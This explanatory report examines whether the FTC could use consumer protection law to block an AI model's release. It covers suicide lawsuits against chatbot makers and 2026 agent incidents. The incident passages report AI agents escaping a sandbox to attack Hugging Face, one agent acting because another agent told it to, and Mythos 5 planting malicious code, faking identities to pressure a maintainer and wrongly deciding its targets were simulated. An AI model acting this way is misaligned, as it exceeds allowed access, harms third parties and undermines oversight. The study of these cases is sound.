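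Some evidence from 2025 suggests that FTC questions can affect AI products without an order to change them. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that received one of the 6(b) orders in September, announced the next month that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters, and mentioned questions from regulators among its reasons. But parents were also suing the company over the deaths of their children, and it might well have done the same without the FTC. Earlier in September, before the FTC sent its orders, OpenAI and Meta had announced changes to how their chatbots respond to distressed teenagers, according to Fortune (2025).

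GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest thing to a release stopped by the 2026 investigation. OpenAI said on 28 September that it was halting the model's release after poor results in safety tests, Walker reported. The FTC was already investigating by then, but the public did not know and the agency had not yet sent its demands. OpenAI's explanation is enough to explain the decision, especially after a summer in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, although the company might also have worried about giving investigators another incident. Nothing public suggests that the FTC asked it to wait.

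## Whether AI systems have already harmed people

In the *Squawk Box* interview, Clayton also said yes when asked whether AI agents had already harmed people. The FTC would have a stronger case against a company whose models had harmed people. Bereaved families have accused chatbots of encouraging suicide, but no court is known to have found that a chatbot caused a death. AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers, but no one is known to have been physically injured as a result.

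### The exchange about Asimov's rule

Joe Kernen, Quick's co-anchor, asked whether Isaac Asimov's rule against harming humans could be built into AI. Quick asked whether some agents had already violated it by encouraging someone to take their own life. Clayton began "Yes. Look" and turned to control and monitoring. He named no case, company or model.

If Clayton meant his "yes" literally, it was a striking admission from the head of the government's AI task force. As a former prosecutor, he knows the significance of answering yes to a yes-or-no question, and he didn't retract it. As intelligence chief, he might also know about incidents that the public does not.

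But guests on live television also commonly begin answers with "Yes. Look" to acknowledge the question before moving on to what they wanted to say. Clayton had also been asked two questions, and his "yes" might have been an answer to Kernen's. He was probably agreeing that the worry was serious. If he had meant to confirm that an AI system had contributed to someone's death, he would probably have said more about it. His answer is therefore weak evidence that this has happened.

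### Asimov's First Law

Asimov, an American science fiction writer, set out three laws of robotics in his 1942 story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires robots to obey people and the Third requires them to protect themselves, but neither applies when it conflicts with an earlier law.

In Asimov's stories, manufacturers build these laws into every robot's brain, and things still go wrong. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury casually send a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Because the robot was expensive, its makers gave it an unusually strong drive to protect itself. It ends up circling the pool, unable to go forward or turn back, until one of the men walks into danger so that the First Law will override the other laws.

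Asimov's First Law is fictional and does not govern AI systems, so Clayton's "yes" can mean only that some system did what the law would forbid. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (2026), L. Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that society tries to constrain AI with long terms of service, safety frameworks and pending bills that few people read.

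The rule would also forbid much more than Quick described. A chatbot that missed the signs of a suicidal crisis and changed the subject would break the First Law through inaction, even if it never encouraged suicide. To obey it, a chatbot might have to contact a user's family or the police whenever the user seemed to be in danger, and many users would object to that.

### Why training gives no guarantee

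Developers try to train models to follow something like the First Law. Once a model has learned to predict text, they have it respond to many requests, including dangerous ones, and people or other models grade the responses against written guidelines. Further training makes responses with good grades more likely. This makes harmful behaviour rarer but does not rule it out, so companies add filters that block some requests and monitors that flag suspicious behaviour.

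Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that this tendency can be unreliable. In July, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had targeted real people during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that in simulated versions of the test, the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

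This would be a problem even for a model with the First Law built in, because the law only protects humans and the model could classify its target as non-human. Asimov pointed out this weakness in his 1957 novel *The Naked Sun*, where a detective explains that the law only stops a robot from doing harm it knows about.

OpenAI found something similar when it investigated its own models' attack on Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it did. Some other agents refused to take part.

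The company also found that a model could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, which the test had left out. This is reassuring about the products people use, but it also suggests that much of their safety comes from software and instructions that somebody can leave out.

### The lawsuits over suicide

The best-known case against a chatbot company is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleges that the company designed its companion chatbots to make children dependent on them, and that one drew her son into a romantic and sexualised relationship. She says it urged him to "come home" in their last exchange. The New York Times reported that the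 same character had earlier told him not to hurt himself, so a jury would have had to weigh conflicting messages.

In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so this ruling was not a finding that the chatbot had caused the death. No jury decided the case, because in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI has since gone bankrupt.

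*Raine v. OpenAI* is closer to Quick's question because the alleged encouragement is more explicit. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died that April. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, gave him information that helped him plan, and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he violated its terms by getting around its safeguards, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

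Both sides could be right about the messages, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still say something dangerous. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. That acknowledgment makes the family's account more plausible, but it does not show what would have happened without ChatGPT.

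The Raines' suit had no known verdict by early December 2026. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents them alongside another firm, has helped bring at least a dozen suits against OpenAI in California. One court is now handling many of these together, probably including the Raines'. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted 13 new complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October, eight of them by state attorneys general. One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Quick may have had these suits in mind when she questioned Clayton two days later.

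Some of the lawsuits involve adults too. A mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. The number of suits makes it harder to dismiss the problem as a single strange conversation, but it's a poor measure of how often chatbots do harm, because publicity attracts new plaintiffs and people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue.

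### How often users show suicidal intent

OpenAI published the most informative company figures in October 2025, estimating that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had roughly 800 million weekly users, which implies about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the estimate could change as its methods improved.

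OpenAI's figure counts people who seem to be in distress, though it is sometimes taken as a count of people ChatGPT has harmed. About 5% of American adults say in government surveys that they have seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people. OpenAI's weekly rate and the surveys' yearly rate aren't directly comparable, and neither measures whether ChatGPT made anyone's distress better or worse. But even a small failure rate would affect many people. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of the users in OpenAI's figure, that would be about 12,000 people a week.

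OpenAI also reported that its newest model at the time behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Because the tests were difficult by design, the other 9% is not an error rate for ordinary use. Performance can also drop in longer conversations. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but to only 86% of longer test conversations.

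### What studies of chatbot replies found

Independent researchers have mostly tested chatbots with invented messages. In a 2025 study in *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and his colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each one directly. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times per chatbot, for a total of 9,000 replies. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the highest risk category. In the next category down, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

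A direct answer is not always harmful, and Gemini was so cautious that it often declined to answer even harmless questions, such as requests for statistics. The study also tested single questions, whereas Garcia and the Raines describe conversations that lasted months.

Other researchers tried longer exchanges. In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, a Polish team sent 29 chatbots, many sold as mental health aids, a series of messages showing increasing suicide risk. None met the researchers' full standard for an adequate response, and about half failed a relaxed one. Many failed to give the right emergency number for the user's country, a much less serious fault than encouraging suicide. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist in Boston, posed as troubled teenagers and proposed harmful or unwise plans to ten therapy and companion bots. The bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals.

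These studies support part of what the families allege. Chatbots sometimes respond badly to people at risk, even when nobody is trying to trick them. But the companies have since replaced the large models tested in 2025, and newer ones may do better. The people in the tests also weren't real, so the researchers couldn't measure whether a bad reply changed what anyone did.

### Whether a chatbot has caused a death

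People in distress are more likely to talk to a chatbot about suicide, so a link between such conversations and suicide would appear even if chatbots made no difference. Researchers cannot ethically test whether chatbots contribute to suicide by exposing suicidal people to harmful replies. They could compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots, or look for changes after a company alters its safeguards. Those studies would need detailed data from the companies and, because suicide is rare, would have to be very large.

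Some evidence suggests that chatbots have also prevented harm. In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Thirty said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. This isn't proof either, because the students were judging what they would otherwise have done, and the survey could not include anyone who had died.

The transcripts are unusually good evidence of exactly what the chatbot wrote and when. If the Raines' account of theirs is accurate, ChatGPT did encourage their son, which is most of what Quick asked about. It is harder to prove that the encouragement caused his death, since suicide usually has several causes and nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot. With so many vulnerable users, it would be surprising if no chatbot had ever contributed to a death. But this is a judgement about likelihood,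 and it doesn't establish that any particular company is responsible for a particular death.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agent incidents are much easier to establish, because the companies involved have admitted them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on very hard exercises when the models escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face in search of solutions. An independent review by METR found that about 700 agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). No human told them to do it. Most already had the correct answers but wrongly treated them as insufficient, so OpenAI concluded that the break-in had not improved their scores.

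The main victim was Hugging Face, whose staff had to rebuild the affected machines and replace stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users download, but it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' or partners' data. OpenAI later said that the agents had obtained limited private data. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reported that OpenAI also confirmed its models had broken into four accounts on four publicly available services.

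None of these accounts mentions a physical injury, largely because of the target. The agents went to Hugging Face because they expected to find answers there, and a website for AI developers can be compromised without physically harming anyone. A similar intrusion into a hospital's network might have endangered patients.

### The UK test

The UK incident involved people more directly. Later that month, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape to get online, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

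In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Mythos 5 also sent messages and files to other people to persuade them to run malicious code. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm and repeated this in October (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) nevertheless said that its model's actions had "impacted real people and organizations". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a volunteer who spends an afternoon dealing with invented strangers loses time and perhaps some trust, even if the attack fails. AISI also acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a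 worse outcome.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A misconfigured test environment had given them internet access.

### Chatbots and agents

Quick asked whether "agents" had encouraged someone to take their own life, but the suicide lawsuits are mostly about conversations with chatbots. Any physical harm from a chatbot's words depends on what the person reading them does next, whereas an agent can act on a computer system directly, so it can steal a password or submit malicious code before anyone has read what it wrote. Agents can also send people messages, as Mythos 5 did. OpenAI began adding autonomous agents to ChatGPT in October, so a single product can now both converse with people and act on computer systems.

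Control and monitoring, which Clayton turned to, are better suited to managing agents than to preventing the deaths Quick was asking about. A company can limit which systems an agent may reach, log its actions and stop it when it goes too far. But to protect a suicidal user, a company has to recognise the danger from what the person writes and respond well, which may mean reading very private conversations.

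If "AI" includes self-driving cars, there is a much clearer case of physical harm. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. The agent incidents of 2026 are not known to have caused comparable harm.

The chatbots in the suicide lawsuits had been released to the public, so a court order blocking their release might have prevented whatever harm they did. Whether the law would count that harm as an injury to consumers is a separate question. Such an order would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model that led it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

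## When releasing a model could break consumer protection law

To stop a release, the FTC has to show that a company is breaking the law or is about to. No FTC rule makes it illegal to release a model without approval. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, which suggests that companies didn't already need permission. The FTC therefore has to rely on Section 5's general ban on deceptive and unfair practices. Both parts can apply to a model that nobody has bought yet, but deception is usually much easier to prove than unfairness.

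### Deception

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement, which courts have broadly followed. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

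The need for a representation is the main obstacle with an unreleased model, because a company that has said nothing about the model has probably misled nobody. But companies usually do say something before a launch, when they brief reporters, sign up customers for early access and publish system cards, which describe a model and its safety test results. Any of these statements could be false. Leaving something out can also be deceptive, usually because it turns a statement into a half-truth. If a company advertised a model's good results in security tests but not its escape from the test environment, the FTC could object to the omission.

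Companies must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. This helps the FTC before a release because it does not have to wait to learn whether the model is safe. If a company advertised a new model as safe for teenagers without any evidence, the advertisement would be deceptive even if the model turned out to be harmless. The FTC took this approach to Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), the underlying model had mainly learned to classify academic writing.

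What a reasonable consumer would understand depends on the audience. A software developer who pays for access to a model might read its system card, but most people who use a chatbot will not. A warning on page 90 of the card could therefore protect the company if it is accused of misleading developers, but not if it is accused of misleading teenagers.

Safety claims will usually be material, because the FTC presumes that consumers care about explicit claims and anything that significantly involves health or safety. A company can try to rebut that presumption.

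### Unfairness

Congress wrote the unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994, as Section 5(n). A practice is unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC has to prove all three. It may use public policy as supporting evidence but not as the main basis for its case, so it can't call a release unfair just because the White House considers the model dangerous.

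The words "likely to cause" let the FTC act before anyone has been hurt. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a case about a hotel chain after hackers broke into its computers three times. It is less clear how likely the injury must be. In 2016 the Commission ruled against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed a file with data on about 9,300 patients. It reasoned that even a low probability could be enough if the possible harm was large. Later that year another appeals court put the order on hold and wrote that "likely" could not reasonably include a low likelihood. The court eventually threw out the order for being too vague, without deciding how likely an injury must be.

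An injury can be substantial if it seriously harms a few people or slightly harms very many. Financial loss and physical injury count, while emotional distress alone usually does not. For an unreleased model, the FTC would have to predict the injury from the company's own tests or from what similar models have done.

Consumers can usually avoid a risk if the company warns them clearly and they can easily choose another product. Chatbot users have plenty of other chatbots to choose from. But a warning is less useful to a suicidal teenager, and no use to someone whose computer the model attacks.

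The final element requires the FTC to count what people would lose without the practice, so the result depends heavily on how it defines the practice. If the practice is "releasing the model", the company can claim every benefit of the model in its defence. An FTC lawyer would much prefer to define it as "releasing the model without a six-week safety test", because the company could then claim mainly the benefit of having the model six weeks sooner.

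### A worked example

Suppose that an invented company, Larch AI, advertises that every model it sells has passed testing by an outside laboratory. It is about to launch a new model to 10 million users and has quietly skipped the test to beat a rival. An internal memo estimates that one user in 100,000 will suffer a serious injury in the first year, for instance by following bad medical advice. The expected number of serious injuries is

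$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 100.$$

The deception case is simple. Larch made an explicit claim about safety, an ordinary customer would think it covered the new model, and it will be false when the model goes on sale. The FTC needs the advertisement, the launch plan and proof that no laboratory tested the model. The case would be just as strong if the memo had predicted no injuries instead of 100.

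Larch could argue that its claim is still true before the launch, since every model it has sold so far passed. The FTC could reply that Larch is already misleading people if it is taking sign-ups for the new model, and that if it isn't, it is about to mislead them on launch day. That reply seems sufficient, because the FTC can act against a violation that is about to happen.

Unfairness is harder to assess. Each user has only a 0.001% chance of serious injury, so injury to any one user is unlikely. But if the memo is right and the injuries are independent, the chance that all 10 million users escape serious injury is about $e^{-100}$, which is practically zero. The FTC would argue that a judge should consider all the users together.

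A helpful precedent is *International Harvester* (1984), which concerned tractors that could spray hot fuel when someone opened the fuel cap. Among about 1.3 million tractors, this had killed one person and burned at least 11 others, or roughly one person per 108,000 tractors. The Commission held that the manufacturer's failure to warn adequately was unfair, but that its silence about such a small risk was not deceptive. Larch has a weaker defense against a deception claim than the manufacturer did, because Larch made an explicit promise.

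However, the tractor injuries had already happened, while the injuries in Larch's memo are only predicted, and Larch's lawyers would attack the estimate. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than 1 in 100,000, Larch would have to follow about 300,000 users for a year and see no serious injuries. A company is unlikely to have such evidence before releasing a model, so the true number of injuries could easily be 10 or 1,000.

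Larch's false advertisement would help the FTC show that users could not avoid the risk, since they thought a laboratory had tested the model. The FTC would still have to compare costs and benefits. Suppose the test takes six weeks, costs $5 million and would lead to changes that prevent half of the injuries. If each injury counts as a loss of $1 million, the test saves $50 million. If the new model is worth $2 a month more to each user than what they use now, the delay costs users $30 million. The total cost is then $35 million, less than the test saves, and the FTC wins on this point. But if the improvement is worth $4 a month, the total cost is $65 million and the FTC loses. Economists for each side could dispute how much the improvement is worth.

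This difference between the two theories mattered when the FTC sued D-Link, a maker of routers and internet cameras, in 2017 over security flaws in its products. The judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified anyone whose data or camera had been compromised, but he let most of the deception claims about D-Link's advertised security go ahead.

Larch could still cure the deception before launch by prominently telling customers that nobody outside the company had tested the model, though it might owe refunds to people who had already paid. The FTC would then have only the unfairness case, which would be weaker because users could now avoid the risk.

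### How a promise becomes enforceable

The FTC can enforce a company's promise even if no law required the company to make it. It has done this with online privacy since 1998, when it accused GeoCities, a web hosting company, of misleading users about what it did with their personal information. The United States had no general privacy law for businesses, but many companies published privacy policies, and the FTC treated breaches of those policies as deception.

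The FTC later did the same with Safe Harbor, a set of privacy principles that the United States had negotiated with the European Union. American companies could join voluntarily from 2000, and those that did told their customers that they followed the principles. In 2011 the FTC charged Google with misrepresenting its compliance when it launched a social network called Buzz.

In *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, Brinsa (2026) argues that AI companies' voluntary safety statements could now become evidence in the same way. This is plausible, but a statement has to reach consumers before it can mislead them. One of Brinsa's examples is an Anthropic test in which Claude was wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access. No customer relied on that statement, so the FTC could use it only indirectly, for example to challenge a public claim that Anthropic's tests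 were properly isolated.

Enforcing the law this way also gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer who has read about Larch would advise the next company to say that it "takes safety seriously", which is too vague for anyone to prove false. Customers would then know less about the product, and the FTC would have fewer claims it could challenge.

### The accord

The AI companies' most prominent safety promise is the accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. News reports give the document two titles: "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies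 Sign White House Accord*, 2026) and "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

The accord is two pages long and sets out four layers of controls, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes one by one:

- Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems.
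- An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from these teams and auditors and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that turning the steps into law might make sense "over time", and said that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" regardless.

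Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring auditors, forming the internal team and announcing a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for the controls and should "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). It has no enforcement mechanism. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but left out the FTC. The omission has no legal effect because the FTC's power over deception comes from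 Congress. A company can also deceive people with a promise that isn't a binding contract.

The FTC could point out that the accord is partly addressed to consumers, since it commits the companies to developing technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", as webindia123 quotes it. The FTC would have a reasonable deception case if a company signed without intending to hire an auditor, or kept telling customers that it followed the accord after it had stopped.

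Failing to follow the accord is a weaker basis for a case. A company's plans can change, so a broken promise does not prove that the promise was misleading when made. Much of the wording is also vague. Companies may have very different standards for "robust internal controls", and Rugaber and colleagues reported that some experts objected to the broad language. A company could also argue that the accord it signed at the White House is a political document, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. This defence would be much less convincing if the company had repeated the promise on its sales pages.

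The December deadlines make some of the commitments easier to check. A company that has no auditor in January has broken the accord, but if it says so publicly, it probably hasn't deceived anyone. If it advertises its model as "independently audited under the White House accord", the FTC has a case about as good as the one against Larch.

Even that case would probably not keep a model off the market. The four layers do not require a model to pass an audit before release, and as Stan noted, the companies have not agreed on when the auditors must finish. A company could release a model in February while the audit is still under way without breaking any promise in the accord.

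### Harm to people who never used the model

Section 5(n) requires injury to "consumers", and Hugging Face was not using an OpenAI product when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Does the harm count?

The injured people do not have to be the company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a website's operator liable for an unfair practice because the site let people create cheques without properly verifying that they owned the bank account. Fraudsters used it to take money from strangers, many of whom had never visited the site. The FTC has also acted against the makers of apps that customers use to secretly track other people's phones.

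It is less clear that a company like Hugging Face is a consumer. Courts have allowed the FTC to protect businesses, especially small ones, when they buy something, but Hugging Face was not buying anything from OpenAI. The FTC would be safer relying on harm to individuals who use Hugging Face, if the agents had exposed their data. OpenAI says its agents obtained only limited private data, so the FTC might struggle to show that this injury was substantial.

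Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that consumer protection law makes companies liable for what their autonomous agents do, while criminal hacking laws may not. Section 5 does not require intent, so it is better suited to an attack that no human planned. People affected by such an attack can also sue. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack rely on California's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

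To challenge a release, the FTC would need to show that the model is likely to do similar things once customers have it. An attack during testing is some evidence of this, but OpenAI found that its usual software and instructions could make such behaviour much rarer. If the unfair practice was careless testing, the natural remedy would be safer testing.

### Rytr and the proposed policy on accuracy

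The FTC has recently become more reluctant to treat an AI product as illegal in itself. In the Rytr case, the FTC alleged, over Ferguson's dissent, that the company gave users the means to deceive people and that its review-writing service was unfair. Rytr settled, and the 2024 consent order barred it from offering any service for generating reviews.

The Commission set the order aside on 22 December 2025. DiResta explains that the Commission found no valid Section 5 violation in the original complaint, and so saw no public benefit in an order that burdened AI innovation. The complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had written deceptive material, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know that customers would use it to break the law.

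An AI company fighting an order against its next model would certainly cite this decision. But the FTC could still argue that the last of these reasons doesn't apply to a developer whose own tests show a model attacking other people's computers, since that developer has reason to know what the model might do.

Most of the agency's recent AI cases have been about false advertising. DiResta describes a case about "Active Listening", an advertising service whose sellers claimed it used AI to target people based on conversations near their phones. The FTC said the service did not listen to anyone and consisted of resold email lists. In another case, the FTC accused Air AI of misleading small businesses about how much they could earn with its products. These products were already for sale, so neither case shows how the FTC would handle a product that was not yet for sale.

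The proposed policy statement of 1 July 2026, which President Trump had ordered the FTC to produce, is also mainly about deception. It concerns what the agency calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the theory. AI companies have led people to expect systems that try to answer accurately, so a company may deceive its users if it secretly trains a model to pursue another goal, such as an ideological one. The company can avoid this by disclosing the goal, but a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

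Under this proposal, the FTC does not treat ordinary mistakes as violations. A model that makes things up because of the limits of the technology does not by itself put the company in violation of Section 5, but the company may violate it by misrepresenting how often this happens. On this view, a company can release an unreliable model as long as it is honest about the unreliability.

Critics object to the government judging accuracy at all. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Arnold & Porter expected companies to complain that words such as "objectivity" are too vague and that decisions about a model's answers are protected speech. The FTC would probably respond to the speech objection by saying that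 it was acting only against misleading commercial statements. Arnold & Porter also expected states to dispute the FTC's suggestion that Section 5 could override some of their AI laws.

The proposal does little to help the FTC stop a dangerous model, and it could also discourage developers from making models safer. Developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests and to answer others cautiously. A company worried about the proposal might disclose this training more clearly, which would be good, but it might also do less of it.

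The statement was still a proposal on 19 August 2026, when DiResta wrote about it.

### Could Section 5 cover catastrophic risk?

Some people worry most that an advanced model might escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. The FTC could try to argue that releasing such a model is unfair because the possible injury is so large.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 100, the same as the number of injuries in the Larch example. But Larch's model would almost certainly hurt some of its users, whereas this model has a 99.99% chance of causing no disaster. A judge could find that Larch's model is "likely to cause" injury and that this model, though obviously worse, is not. The FTC could revive its argument from the LabMD case that a severe enough harm makes up for a low probability. This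 is a sensible way to think about risk but a strained reading of "likely".

The FTC has been criticized before for stretching its authority over unfair practices. In 1978 it proposed limits on television advertisements for sugary foods aimed at children, and a Washington Post editorial accused it of becoming a "great national nanny", as Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts. Congress responded in 1980 by barring the agency from using unfairness as a basis for rules on children's advertising. In 1994 Congress added the limits in Section 5(n), partly to prevent a repeat.

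Courts have also become stricter about agencies claiming new powers. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rely on a little-used part of an old law to shift the country's electricity away from coal. A power to decide which advanced AI models Americans may use looks at least as significant. Congress has been debating AI legislation without agreeing on any such power, which would make a judge more suspicious of an agency claiming it. Ferguson used the doctrine in 2024, when he dissented from the FTC's attempt to ban most agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor.

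*Loper Bright* adds another difficulty, because a judge would decide what "likely" and "consumers" mean without deferring to the FTC. The agency's expertise might still help persuade the judge about facts, such as how a model behaved in a test.

The best reply is that Congress chose broad words on purpose. It could not have listed every harmful practice in 1938, so it wrote a general ban and later added the three-part test to limit it. Applying that test to a new product is the FTC's ordinary work. In *Wyndham*, the hotel chain argued that Section 5 did not cover cybersecurity because Congress had addressed it in narrower laws, and the court disagreed. The Supreme Court has mostly used the major questions doctrine against policies that affect a whole industry or millions of people, and a lawsuit against one company over one model is much smaller in scope.

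This reply would probably succeed if the FTC had evidence that a particular model was likely to injure people and the company planned to sell it anyway. It would probably fail if the agency's argument applied to every advanced model, because the FTC would then in effect be claiming the power to license them. The agency would tend to rely on the broader argument in cases of catastrophic risk, since evidence about a disaster that has never happened is mostly evidence about what advanced models in general might do.

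## Asking a court to block a release

The FTC's best legal route to stopping a launch is Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal judge to forbid a violation that is happening or about to happen. Halm (2022), in *Returning to the Statutory Text*, describes the early FTC as "largely toothless" and says this changed in the 1970s, when Congress gave it this power. If Clayton had a particular mechanism in mind when he said yes, it was probably this one. The agency regularly uses it against scams and mergers, but is not known to have used it to stop the first sale of a consumer product.

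### The wording of Section 13(b)

Under *15 U.S.C. § 53*, as published by OpenJurist, the Commission must first have "reason to believe" that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" a law the FTC enforces, and that stopping the company while the agency pursues its own case would be in the public interest. This is a low threshold, because the commissioners judge it themselves when they vote to sue. The phrase "reason to believe" also appears in Section 5. In *FTC v. Standard Oil of California* (1980), the Supreme Court refused to let an oil company challenge the FTC's "reason to believe" before the agency's case had finished.

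The judge then weighs the equities, meaning the harm an order would do or prevent, and considers how likely the FTC is to win the case. If an order would serve the public interest, the judge can grant a temporary restraining order, which usually lasts days or weeks, or a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case is over. The FTC doesn't have to post a bond, which private companies usually must do to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. Even a one-month delay could cause enormous losses for a large AI company.

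Congress meant these orders to keep things as they were while the FTC's own administrative judge heard the case. An order therefore lapses if the FTC does not file its administrative complaint by the court's deadline, which can be no more than 20 days after the order is issued.

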